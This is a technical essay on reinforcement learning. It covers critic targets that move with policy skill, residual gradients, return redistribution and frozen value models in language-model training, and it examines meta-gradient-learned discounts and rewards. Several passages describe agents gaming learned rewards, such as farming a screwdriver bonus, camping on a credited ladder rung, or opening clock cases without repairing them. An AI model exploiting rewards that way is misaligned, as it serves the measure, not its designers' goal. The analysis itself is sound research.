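Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a path. Turning left always gives a reward of 1. Turning right gives a reward of 10 if the agent then makes five correct moves, but any wrong move ends the episode with no reward. The current policy gets all five moves right 5% of the time, so turning right is worth $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ under that policy. If the policy takes each branch half the time, the fork has a value of 0.75, and the advantage is $+0.25$ for left and $-0.25$ for right. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to turn left.

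With a success rate of $q$, turning right is worth $10q$, so the recommended turn changes from left to right when $q$ passes 10%. To reach that point, if all five moves are equally hard, the policy's accuracy per move has to rise from about 55% to just over 63%. At a 30% success rate, turning right is worth three times as much as turning left.

Not every critic depends on ability in this way. Q-learning, a method from 1989, uses the target $r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it does. Once Q-learning has found the five correct moves, its value for the right branch is 10, even if the policy that gathers the data still fails 19 times in 20.

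A standard grid task shows how the two kinds of critic differ. The agent walks from a start to a goal beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1, and falling gives -100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time. Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns a longer path away from the edge because its values account for falls caused by random actions. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and collects less reward during training because the agent sometimes falls. If the rate of random actions gradually declines to zero, both methods eventually learn the shortest path.

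#### How an early verdict can become permanent

Turning left at the fork gives the policy no practice at the right branch. Suppose it takes 1,000 attempts at that branch to raise the success rate there from 5% to 10%. If the policy turns right half the time, this takes 2,000 episodes. If training has already reduced right turns to 1%, it takes 100,000 episodes, and a policy that always turns left will never reach 10%. The advice to turn left remains correct for this policy only because following it keeps the policy from improving at the right branch.

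Too little exploration can also preserve an underestimate, as in the agents that Hung and colleagues studied. Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time, which makes the right branch worth 2. An agent tries each branch once and then always takes the one with the higher average reward. Its first attempt on the right has an 80% chance of failing. If it fails, the right branch averages 0 against 1 for the left, and the agent never tries it again. In a standard test on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, a greedy agent like this found the best action in only about a third.

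Q-learning has the same weakness. It is guaranteed to find the best values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so even a critic whose targets don't depend on how well the current policy performs still needs a policy that explores.

#### Why this isn't drift

The reward at the fork never changes, so the snapshot test shows no drift. The critic's estimate for the right branch changes as the policy gains or loses skill, but so does the quantity it estimates, because an on-policy critic is supposed to estimate the return that the current policy would collect.

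The difference matters if the policy later improves. If a better network raises the agent's success rate on the right to 30%, and the agent still tries that branch occasionally, the critic's estimate will rise to 3 and the policy will turn right. This recovery is possible because the reward the critic learns from is fixed. In the two-parameter example, joint ascent ruled out recovery because the reward for the hard outcome had also fallen to zero.

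### What happens if the gradient reaches the target

When the critic is a neural network with parameters $w$, the temporal-difference error contains those parameters twice, once in the prediction $V_w(s_t)$ and once in the target. The usual update ignores the second appearance:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, \delta_t\, \nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

Researchers call this a semi-gradient, because it treats the target as a constant and moves only the prediction. The full gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_t^2$ gives a different update:

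$$\Delta w = \alpha\, \delta_t \left( \nabla_w V_w(s_t) - \gamma \nabla_w V_w(s_{t+1}) \right)$$

The extra term moves the target toward the prediction. Suppose the critic values an open case at 2 and a freed gear at 6, with no discount and a step size of 0.1. After the robot frees the gear, the semi-gradient raises the value of the open case to 2.4 and leaves the other value alone. The full gradient also lowers the value of the freed gear to 5.6, even though nothing has gone wrong with the gear. Part of the reduction in error therefore comes from lowering the target.

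#### The A-split example

A small problem known as the A-split shows where this leads. Every episode starts in A and moves to B or C with equal chance. B then pays 1 and C pays 0, with no discount. The correct values are 1 for B, 0 for C and ½ for A. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the critic's estimates, stored separately so that each can take any value. The expected sum of squared temporal-difference errors in an episode is

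$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(b-a)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c-a)^2 + c^2\right]$$

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

$$a = \frac{b+c}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{1+a}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{a}{2}$$

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives $a = (1+2a)/4$, so $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, $b = \tfrac{3}{4}$ and $c = \tfrac{1}{4}$. Every step then has an error of size ¼, for a total squared error of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{8}$ per episode. The correct values have no error on the second step but an error of size ½ on the first, for a total squared error of ¼. Minimising the squared error therefore gives the critic wrong values, because two small errors add less to the total than the one large error that chance makes unavoidable under the correct values. The semi-gradient finds the correct values because it never adjusts the values of B or C to reduce the error at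 A.

The distortion also depends on how often the policy reaches each state. If the agent moves from A to B with probability $p$, the same calculation gives

$$a = p, \qquad b = \frac{1+p}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{p}{2}$$

At $p = 0.05$, B has a value of 0.525, although it always gives a reward of 1, while C has a value of 0.025, close to the correct 0. An agent that could either enter B or take a certain reward of 0.6 would wrongly take the 0.6. At $p = 0.95$, B is nearly right at 0.975 and C is far too high at 0.475. The full gradient pulls the value of a rarely reached state toward the usual outcome, so good states that the policy seldom reaches are valued too low and bad ones too high.

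#### Baird's residual gradient

In *Residual Algorithms*, Baird (1995) nevertheless proposed differentiating the target as well as the prediction, because semi-gradient updates can make a critic's values grow without limit. Suppose two states share a parameter and have values $w$ and $2w$. The agent moves from the first to the second and receives no reward, so the correct $w$ is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the error on this move is $1.8w - w = 0.8w$. A semi-gradient step with $\alpha = 0.1$ increases $w$ by 8%, which raises the target more than the prediction. After 100 such steps, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value. A full-gradient step instead shrinks $w$ by 6.4%, so $w$ approaches 0.

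The runaway growth occurs because the critic trains only on the move out of the first state. If it also trains on the move from the second state to the end of the episode, which gives no reward, the error there is $-2w$ and the update lowers $w$ by 40%, outweighing the 8% increase. Divergence is therefore mainly a danger in off-policy training, where the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated, although on-policy training can also diverge with nonlinear networks.

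*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) returned to this argument. Semi-gradient methods had been very successful in practice, including in DQN, which learned to play Atari games at a human level, but most of them can diverge with off-policy data or nonlinear networks. Residual-gradient methods perform gradient descent on a real loss and, under mild conditions, converge to a local minimum.

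The main objection is that the minimum may be in the wrong place, as in the A-split. Baird's method can avoid that failure by minimising the square of the Bellman error, which is the *average* error in each state. At the correct values for the A-split, the jumps of $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ out of A cancel, so the Bellman error is zero. But estimating the square of an average without bias requires two independent samples of the next state. A simulator can rewind and produce a second sample, but an agent in the real world gets only one. With one sample, the method goes back to minimising the squared temporal-difference error.

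Even two samples don't help if the critic can't distinguish every state. Suppose A is really two states that look identical, one always leading to B and the other always leading to C. Every transition after the start is deterministic, so averaging over next states has no effect, and the residual gradient again gives B and C values of ¾ and ¼. The learner sees the same data as in the original A-split, but the two problems have different Bellman-error minima, so it can't determine which minimum to seek from any amount of data. Residual-gradient methods are also much slower in practice.

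Baird suggested a compromise that weights the extra term by a number $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. In the example with values $w$ and $2w$, any $\varphi$ above 5/9 prevents runaway growth when the step size is small. With $\varphi = 0.6$ and one sample per step, however, the A-split values settle at 0.81 for B and 0.19 for C. The compromise is therefore stable but still leaves an error in the values, though a smaller one than the full extra term produces. Many deep reinforcement-learning systems instead keep the semi-gradient and compute the target from an older copy of the critic, refreshed at intervals.

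### Moving the return to earlier steps

A critic can take many episodes to credit a late reward to the action that produced it. Return redistribution tries to shorten this by learning a new reward for each step from the return of the whole episode. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced the best-known method. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes it as training a recurrent network to predict an episode's return, then dividing that prediction into contributions from individual steps. The network is trained on the actual return from the environment, so its target is not bootstrapped.

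For the household robot, such a network would learn to predict an average return of 2 when the robot starts a clock repair, because a successful repair earns 10 and 20% of repairs succeed. The redistributed reward for starting the repair is 2, the increase in predicted return from a baseline of 0. The last step earns 8 if the clock works and $-2$ if it doesn't. If the robot improves until half its repairs succeed, retraining the network raises the reward for starting to 5 and changes the reward for the last step to $+5$ or $-5$.

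This learned reward changes with the policy's ability, but the best policy stays the same. The redistributed rewards still add up to 10 for a working clock and 0 for a failure, whatever the current success rate. If the new rewards in every episode sum to the original return, every policy keeps its original expected return, so the ranking of policies can't change. If the network's prediction is imperfect, the method can preserve the sum by adding the remaining difference to the last step.

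The condition no longer holds if the agent discounts future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, sweeping was worth 1.8 under the original rewards and repairing was worth 1.62. Redistribution gives the repair a reward of 2 at the first step, where it isn't discounted, and the later adjustments average to zero, so repairing is now worth 2 and beats sweeping. Moving rewards to earlier steps has made a slow task look better than it does under the original discounted return.

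Shortening the delay can greatly reduce training time. *RUDDER* compared its new method with others on a task with an adjustable delay. Q-learning took about 19 times as long as the new method to learn the task when the delay was 10, and about 100 times as long when it was 35. A Monte Carlo method, which learns from complete returns, took about 3 times as long as the new method at the shorter delay and 13 times as long at the longer one.

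Other redistribution methods don't necessarily preserve the sum. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* describes some that fit step rewards to the episode's return by least squares, and one that spreads the return evenly over all the steps. A least-squares fit can have larger errors on rare episodes, as any shared network can. If the fitted rewards for a successful repair add up to only 6, repairing is worth 1.2, which is less than sweeping even without a discount. Refitting the rewards as successes become rarer could then cause real drift.

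#### Synthetic returns and counterfactual contributions

The synthetic returns method trains a network to predict each reward from the states that came before it, as a sum of one contribution per state. The outside signal is again the environment's reward. When the agent visits a state, it receives that state's learned contribution as a bonus. Because this bonus is added to the reward it predicts, the total for an episode can change. For example, if a robot earns a bonus for picking up a screwdriver because doing so contributes to later repairs, it may collect the bonus many times by putting the screwdriver down and picking it up again. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the bonuses preserve the ranking of policies, so they may change which policy is best.

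Counterfactual contribution analysis leaves the reward alone and changes how the policy gets credit for it. It learns how much more likely an action made a rewarding outcome than the policy's usual mix of actions would have. For action $a$ in state $s$ and a later outcome $u$, the coefficient is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u \mid s,a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1$$

Suppose the robot chooses each task half the time, with no discount. It produces a working clock in 10% of all episodes and in 20% of those where it chooses repair, so the coefficient is $0.2/0.1 - 1 = 1$ for repairing and $-1$ for sweeping. Averaged over episodes, the clock's reward of 10 contributes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ to the credit for repairing. Likewise, the clean floor, with its reward of 2 and overall frequency of 45%, contributes $-0.9$. The sum is 0.1, which equals the advantage of repairing.

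The probabilities in this formula depend on the current policy, so the coefficients have to change as the policy learns. Exact coefficients give the correct policy gradient for the original reward and therefore leave the best policy unchanged. Errors in the coefficients can still move the policy in the wrong direction, as an inaccurate critic can.

### Training the critic first and freezing it

When developers train language models with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, they commonly freeze the reward model and train the critic alongside the policy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* that training the critic during policy training is redundant, because no new human judgements are added. They instead train a value model in advance, on the data that would otherwise train the reward model, and then freeze it. The value model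 scores each partial answer by how good the finished answer is likely to be.

Huang and colleagues compared their frozen value model with PPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. For Llama3-8B trained from its base version, the two methods scored almost the same, with 11.8 for the frozen value model and 11.7 for PPO. The gap was larger for models that had already learned to follow instructions, where the frozen value model scored 24.7 against PPO's 19.4 for Mistral 7B and 39.2 against 36.3 for Llama3-8B. The frozen value model also reduced memory use by 30 to 40% and training time by 30 to 45%.

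Huang and colleagues also tested how well each value model judged answers from held-out data. With Llama3-8B, the pretrained model scored 68.1 and the PPO critic 60.6. On prompts from a different dataset, they scored 63.3 and 57.5. The researchers attribute the gap to the critic's close ties to the current policy, which make it best at predicting returns for answers that policy is likely to write. But the comparison favours the pretrained model, which was trained to judge answers from many sources, while a PPO critic estimates the future return of one policy.

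Their claim of equivalence also depends on a strong assumption, that the frozen model and the learned critic are both close to the current policy's true action-values. They prove that the two then give nearly the same policy gradient. The policy changes during training, so a frozen model can stay close only if it can adjust its estimates using information about the new policy, or if the values hardly depend on the policy. Huang and colleagues try the first approach by giving the model samples of a policy's answers to other prompts. They also argue that a finished answer earns the same reward whichever policy wrote it. That is true, but the value of a half-written proof still depends on whether the policy can complete it.

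In the fork example, a critic frozen when the policy succeeded 5% of the time would keep valuing the right branch at 0.5, even after the success rate reached 30% and the branch was worth 3. Freezing the critic stops the target from moving, but its values still reflect the limits of the policies that produced its training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new preference data.

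### When a value is mistaken for a reward

A critic's value estimates depend on what the current policy can achieve, but this does little harm while a separate reward can correct them. The estimates are more dangerous when they become part of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses what happens when a reward function gives credit to states that are useful only as steps toward something else.

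Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an instrumental state, which has a reward of $-1$. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward $M$ and then sends it back to the common state. The aim is to maximise the average reward per step. The best policy always moves, and earns

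$$\frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives $+1$ instead of $-1$. Under this reward, an agent that keeps moving earns $101/102$, or 0.99 per step, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 1. Staying therefore scores higher under the learned reward, even though it earns $-1$ per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. The terminal goal still has a hundred times the learned reward of the instrumental state, but the agent can reach it only about once in a hundred steps.

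Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by mixing the true reward with the value function of the best policy. In this numerical case, giving the value function just over 2% of the weight is enough to make it optimal to stay. They prove more generally that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect in the three-state example when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

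Learning from human comparisons can produce this mixture. Suppose a person compares two moves from the same state and prefers the one with better prospects. That choice depends on the values of the two next states. Standard reward models are fitted as if choices depended only on the rewards within the clips, so they learn the difference in value as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues show that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons of single moves that link all the states. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. Christiano and colleagues had suggested that the same effect helped their agents.

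Something similar happened in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and trained agents stayed there indefinitely. They could return to the rung repeatedly, whereas completing the level ended the game. Marklund and colleagues expect problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to occupy. They prove this only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work.

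All of this can happen with a fixed reward, so it isn't necessarily drift. The value function in the three-state example is the best policy's, so it stays the same however badly the agent acts. But if the people comparing clips judge a half-finished repair by what this robot is likely to do next, their preferences depend on the robot's present ability. A clumsy robot would then earn little reward for an open clock case, and each round of new labels could move the reward toward tasks the robot already does well. Fresh human labels would not correct this, because they would also reflect the policy's value function.

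Marklund and colleagues point to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed how to reward progress without changing which policies are better. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ can be any fixed function of the state. In the three-state example, with no discount, an agent gains $\Phi$ on entering the instrumental state, loses it on leaving and gets nothing extra for staying. Staying therefore still earns $-1$ per step. If $\Phi$ is the critic's value function, the original reward plus this addition equals the temporal-difference error.

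Rewarding an agent for an increase in value can be safe even where rewarding it for being in a valuable state is disastrous. In related work from 2024 that Marklund and colleagues discuss, Knox and colleagues concluded that a reward model preserves the best behaviour if it learns the exact advantage of each action under the best policy. In their experiments, however, agents often performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated that advantage.

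## Reward and return functions tuned by meta-gradient

A critic's target moves because the policy changes, while the reward and discount stay fixed. Some systems also train the discount, the reward or the whole training target during the run, adjusting it in the direction that would have made the last policy update more successful. They compute that direction with a meta-gradient, the gradient of later performance with respect to the parameters of the reward or return used in an earlier update.

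### Learning the discount during training

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to two numbers that define the return. One is the discount $\gamma$, and the other, $\lambda$, sets how much the return relies on rewards the agent later received rather than on the critic's estimate of them. Let $\phi$ stand for these two numbers and $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy and critic.

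Training begins with an ordinary update on a sample of experience $\tau$, using the learned return:

$$\theta' = \theta + f(\tau, \theta, \phi)$$

The algorithm then measures the updated policy on a fresh sample $\tau'$. For this measurement it computes the return with fixed reference values $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which training never changes. Finally, it differentiates the measured performance $J$ back through the update:

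$$\frac{\partial J(\tau', \theta', \phi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial J(\tau', \theta', \phi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\partial \theta'}\;\frac{d\theta'}{d\phi}$$

The first factor is the direction the new policy should move to score better. The second is how a small change in $\phi$ would have moved that policy. If the two agree, $\phi$ increases. In their large experiments, Xu and colleagues counted only the effect of $\phi$ on the latest update.

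Suppose the household robot picks each task half the time and the learned discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, so repairing is worth 1.62 and sweeping 1.8. A single logistic parameter $\theta$ makes repairing more likely as it rises. With a step size of 1, the update lowers $\theta$ by $0.25 \times 0.18 = 0.045$, giving $\theta'$. Repairing is worth $2\gamma^2$, which has a slope of 3.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so $\theta'$ rises with $\gamma$ at a rate of $0.25 \times 3.6 = 0.9$. If the reference is undiscounted, it values repairing at 2.0, and performance rises with $\theta'$ at a rate of $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. The meta-gradient is the product of these two rates, 0.045. Two meta-gradient steps of size 1 raise the discount from 0.9 to 0.945 and then to 0.992, where the learned return also favours repairing.

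With a reference discount of 0.9, the same calculation gives $0.9 \times (-0.045)$, or about $-0.04$, so the learned discount falls. The meta-gradient can improve how the agent pursues the reference objective, but it can't correct a reference discount that is too low.

Training directly on the reference return can be slow because distant rewards add noise. Many algorithms learn faster with a lower discount, especially early in training. Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a ten-step process in which steady rewards of 0.1 alternate with random rewards that average zero. They gave each state its own discount and measured prediction error against the undiscounted return. The learned discounts became low in the noisy states, which cut the return off there, and high in the others.

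#### Results on Atari

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of play per game. Scores put random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. The baseline, IMPALA, was the same kind of agent with a fixed return. These are the medians with a discount of 0.995, used either throughout training or as the reference:

| Adjusted by meta-gradient | Starting from positions in human play | Starting with random idle moves |
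|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| $\lambda$ | 214.2% | 246.5% |
| $\gamma$ | 267.9% | 275.5% |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 292.9% | 287.6% |

The best result was a record in 2018, and most of the gain came from tuning the discount. The hand-chosen reference discount mattered nearly as much. On the human starts, changing IMPALA's fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 alone raised its score from 144.4% to 211.9%. With 0.99 as the reference, tuning both parameters by meta-gradient reached only 221.6%.

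A critic that has learned to predict a short-sighted return becomes inaccurate when the discount rises, and the policy may also have specialised in the old return. Xu and colleagues therefore gave both networks the current discount as an extra input. With this input, adjusting the discount produced a median of 267.9% on the human starts, compared with 183% without it and 211.9% for the baseline, which used a fixed discount.

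### Why the reference return has to stay fixed

If the learned return also served as the measure of performance, a critic could reduce its prediction error by moving to a return that is easier to predict.

Suppose that each step of a three-step task gives a reward of 1, and the last step adds a bonus of 10 in half of all episodes. The undiscounted return is 3 or 13, so the best forecast is 8, with an expected squared error of 25. With a discount of $\gamma$, the lowest possible error is $25\gamma^4$. Gradient descent on this error lowers $\gamma$ toward 0, where the return is always 1 and the forecast is perfect. The critic then predicts nothing about the bonus, which was the only uncertain part of the task.

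Measuring error against a fixed reference, such as the undiscounted return, prevents this. A forecast of 1 then has an expected squared error of $25 + 7^2 = 74$, so the meta-gradient pushes $\gamma$ back up.

Policy training without a fixed reference also fails because the measured return can increase while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Raising $\gamma$ has this effect if later rewards are positive. If the agent could adjust the rewards too, the result would be cooperative training, as in the two-outcome example.

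The updated policy should also be scored on new episodes. If the robot happens to repair a clock in one episode, an update on that episode makes repairing more likely, and scoring the new policy on the same episode counts that luck twice. Xu and colleagues therefore used separate samples for updating and scoring.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) later went further, replacing the whole return with a neural network that takes a stretch of experience and outputs a target. The agent makes several updates toward these targets, and a standard return on new experience then supplies the meta-gradient. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to meet a falling pellet, the network received only three steps at a time, too few to play perfectly by looking ahead. The agent still learned to play perfectly, which required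 the network to discover bootstrapping. On Atari, the method's median score eventually overtook that of a strong actor-critic baseline.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to find a learning rule for both the policy and its predictions, based on the experience of a population of agents in many environments (*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, *Nature*). On Atari, the rule, called Disco57, reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86 (the average of the middle half of the results), higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not part of its training. A second rule, Disco103, did better still after training on more varied environments.

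The discovered rule still depends on the policy, even though the games supplied the scores. According to Oh and colleagues, its predictions reflect things such as upcoming large rewards and how random the policy's future choices will be. A rule that has to work for many agents in many games probably can't fit one policy as closely as a return tuned during a single run can.

### Learned rewards judged by the task

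Meta-gradients can also train a reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, separated the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, from an intrinsic reward, which a network learns and which exists only to help the policy improve. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two. The intrinsic reward trains on the task reward alone:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{task}+\text{learned}}(\theta), \qquad \phi' = \phi + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{task}}(\theta')\,\nabla_\phi \theta'$$

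Here $\phi$ denotes the parameters of the intrinsic reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A change in $\phi$ counts as an improvement only if the resulting policy collects more task reward, regardless of how much intrinsic reward the network outputs.

The idea comes from the optimal rewards framework, which Satinder Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent with limited time, memory or data may never find the best policy for the reward its designer cares about. Giving the agent a different reward might lead it to score higher on the designer's reward. Earlier researchers searched for such rewards exhaustively or learned them for agents that plan with a model of the environment. Zheng and colleagues extended the method to agents that learn by policy gradient.

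Zheng and colleagues tested the learned reward on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each, and it beat the baseline on most of them. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because they plotted its best results from a search over two extra settings. They also scored each updated policy on the episode that had produced the update, with a correction for the change in policy. This saves data but brings back the problem that the same luck affects both the update and its score.

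#### How the learned reward follows the policy's ability

Suppose the robot's intrinsic reward is a bonus $b$ for starting a clock repair, and $p$ is the probability that it chooses repair. With the same logistic parameter as before, no discount and small steps, the meta-gradient for $b$ is approximately

$$\alpha\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(Q_{\text{repair}} - Q_{\text{sweep}})$$

where the two action-values count only the task reward. At a 20% success rate, repairing is worth 2.0 and sweeping 1.8, so the bonus rises. If the robot succeeds only 10% of the time, repairing is worth 1.0, and the bonus falls below zero. The reward that trains the policy has then turned against repairing because the robot is bad at it, although its owner values clocks as much as ever. The snapshot test would count this as drift toward the achievable.

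Unlike the drift in the two-outcome example, this shift can reverse. If a better network raises the success rate to 50%, repairing is worth 5 and the meta-gradient becomes positive. But recovery may be very slow, because the factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice, once for the policy update and once for the measurement afterwards. At $p = 0.01$, the meta-gradient is about 640 times weaker than at $p = 0.5$ for the same difference in value. A fixed task reward therefore allows the learned reward to return to the right goal, but doesn't ensure that it will do so soon.

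#### Rewards for a whole lifetime of learning

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) trains an intrinsic reward over many lifetimes, each consisting of hundreds of episodes. Every lifetime starts with a randomly initialised policy and a task drawn from a set. The policy is trained only on the intrinsic reward, which is itself trained to increase the task reward collected over the entire lifetime. The reward network retains information from earlier episodes, so it can reward the agent for visiting a new place and stop once the agent has observed what is there.

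In one test, an agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to exploit an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The learned reward encouraged it to visit unexplored locations until it found the goal, and then to return there. In another test, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward for the currently better object turned negative. The policy became more random and adapted quickly when the values swapped.

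In a harder test, the agent had to collect a key before opening one of three boxes. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, but agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. The learned rewards also worked for agents with rearranged controls and for Q-learning agents, although the rewards had been trained only with actor-critic agents.

Restarting the policy should limit drift. The reward must then work for many new policies throughout their training, so one that suits only the behavior of a half-trained policy will score badly. This requires a lot of training on related tasks, which is possible in small grid worlds but often isn't elsewhere. If the controls stay the same, transferring a learned policy can also work better than transferring a reward, as it did for one of the two methods that Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison.

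### The bias toward quick results

Zheng and colleagues also trained the intrinsic reward on the return from single episodes. This did worse in the three environments where finding the best policy required exploration over several episodes. An episode spent trying an unknown object may end in a loss even if the information helps in later episodes. A single-episode objective therefore penalises intrinsic rewards that encourage the attempt.

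The household robot has the same difficulty. Suppose it repairs clocks with 10% success and needs 200 attempts to reach 50%, with no improvement until then. Each attempt is worth 1.0 on average, while sweeping is worth 1.8, so the robot loses 160 in reward while practicing. Afterwards, each attempt is worth 5 on average, which is 3.2 more than sweeping, and the robot makes up the loss in 50 more episodes. A bonus for repairing is worthwhile over any period longer than 250 episodes. But a meta-gradient that measures performance after one update captures only the loss of 0.8 per attempt, so it lowers the bonus every time. The reference return is fixed and correct here, and the bias comes from when the algorithm measures performance.

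Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this problem for learning rates, the step sizes used in training. They minimised a noisy bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Lowering the learning rate improves the loss immediately by reducing jitter in the steep directions, but it slows progress in the shallow ones. A schedule that always chose the best rate for the next step ended with a loss of 63.86, while one optimised for the loss after 250 steps ended at 4.25.

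The effect was also large in a real network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues chose one schedule for its results after 100 steps and another for those after 20,000. By step 20,000, the training loss under the short-horizon schedule was more than a thousand times larger than under the other. The bias disappeared in the bowl-shaped problem when they removed the noise, and they proved that it also disappears when every direction has the same steepness and noise.

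These experiments concerned learning rates, so the size of the effect may be different for learned rewards. The cause still applies, because a change gets credit if it helps immediately but not if it helps only later. When the change is to a reward, immediate gains usually come from things the policy can already do.

#### Looking further ahead

One remedy is to measure performance after more updates, but differentiating through thousands of them takes too much memory and computation. In the lifetime experiments, Zheng and colleagues stopped the meta-gradient after a limited number of updates and used a second critic to estimate the task reward the agent would collect in the rest of its lifetime.

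*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) introduces another method. After the usual $K$ updates, the algorithm continues training for another $L-1$ updates, takes one step on the ordinary objective, and uses the resulting agent as a target. It then adjusts the learned update rule so that the first $K$ updates bring the agent closer to that target, which it treats as a constant, as in a semi-gradient. The meta-gradient therefore reflects the later updates without backpropagation through them.

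Flennerhag and colleagues tested this on the same 57 Atari games. Their baseline, which already used meta-gradients to tune its discount and other settings, had a median score of about 350%. With $L = 1$, the new method reached about 500%, or about 520% when the agent had to match the target's value estimates as well as its policy. Extending the target to $L = 4$ raised the score to about 610%. The researchers attributed roughly 30% of the total gain to the longer horizon and the rest to better-behaved gradients.

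The last step on the ordinary objective matters because training a system only to reach its own future state faster does not favor good future states over bad ones. When Flennerhag and colleagues built the target entirely from the learned update rule, training could degenerate, and they concluded that "some grounding is necessary".

Longer horizons also introduce estimation errors. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) showed that common methods give a biased meta-gradient even after one update, because they evaluate a policy produced by a noisy update as if it came from the average update. With two or more updates, errors in the estimated second derivatives add further bias. Neither error specifically favours easy outcomes, so correcting them would not remove the short-horizon bias.

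### When it helps to fit the reward to the learner

A reward that depends on the current policy isn't always a fault. An accurate reward can be nearly useless for training if it gives almost everything the policy does the same score. Treat a whole episode as one action, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward under the current policy. The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

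and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \;\le\; \mathrm{sd}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}$$

If the standard deviation of the reward is close to zero, so is the gradient, even if the reward is accurate. Suppose a robot repairs a clock in one of every 10,000 episodes, and the reward is 1 for a working clock and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.01. A second reward also gives 0.5 for opening the clock's case, which the robot does in 30% of episodes. Its standard deviation is about 0.23, so the limit on the gradient is 23 times higher.

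Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly than a less accurate one if its rewards vary less under the current policy. This variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model well may train another poorly. High variance permits fast learning, but random scores also have high variance, so the policy learns something useful only if the rewards are accurate enough.

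A 2026 classification divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial. All three can occur in the robot example with no discount, where repairing is worth 2.0 and sweeping 1.8. Overrating sweeping by 0.5 is harmful because it makes sweeping look better than repairing. Overrating both tasks by the same amount is benign because only the difference affects the policy. Underrating sweeping by 1 is beneficial because it speeds up learning. If the robot starts by repairing clocks in 1% of episodes and follows the average gradient, it needs about 540 units of training time to reach 50% with the correct values, but only about 90 with the error.

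That beneficial error lowers the score for what the robot already does, which is the opposite of drifting toward what it can achieve. Giving credit for opening the case moves the reward toward something the robot can achieve, and this may also be beneficial if opening cases eventually leads to working clocks. The credit can become harmful later, when a more skilful robot could collect it by opening cases and leaving the clocks broken. A meta-gradient based only on working clocks can then remove the credit, provided the robot still finishes some repairs and the measurement covers enough time to count them.

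## Reward learning that the agent can steer toward an easier goal

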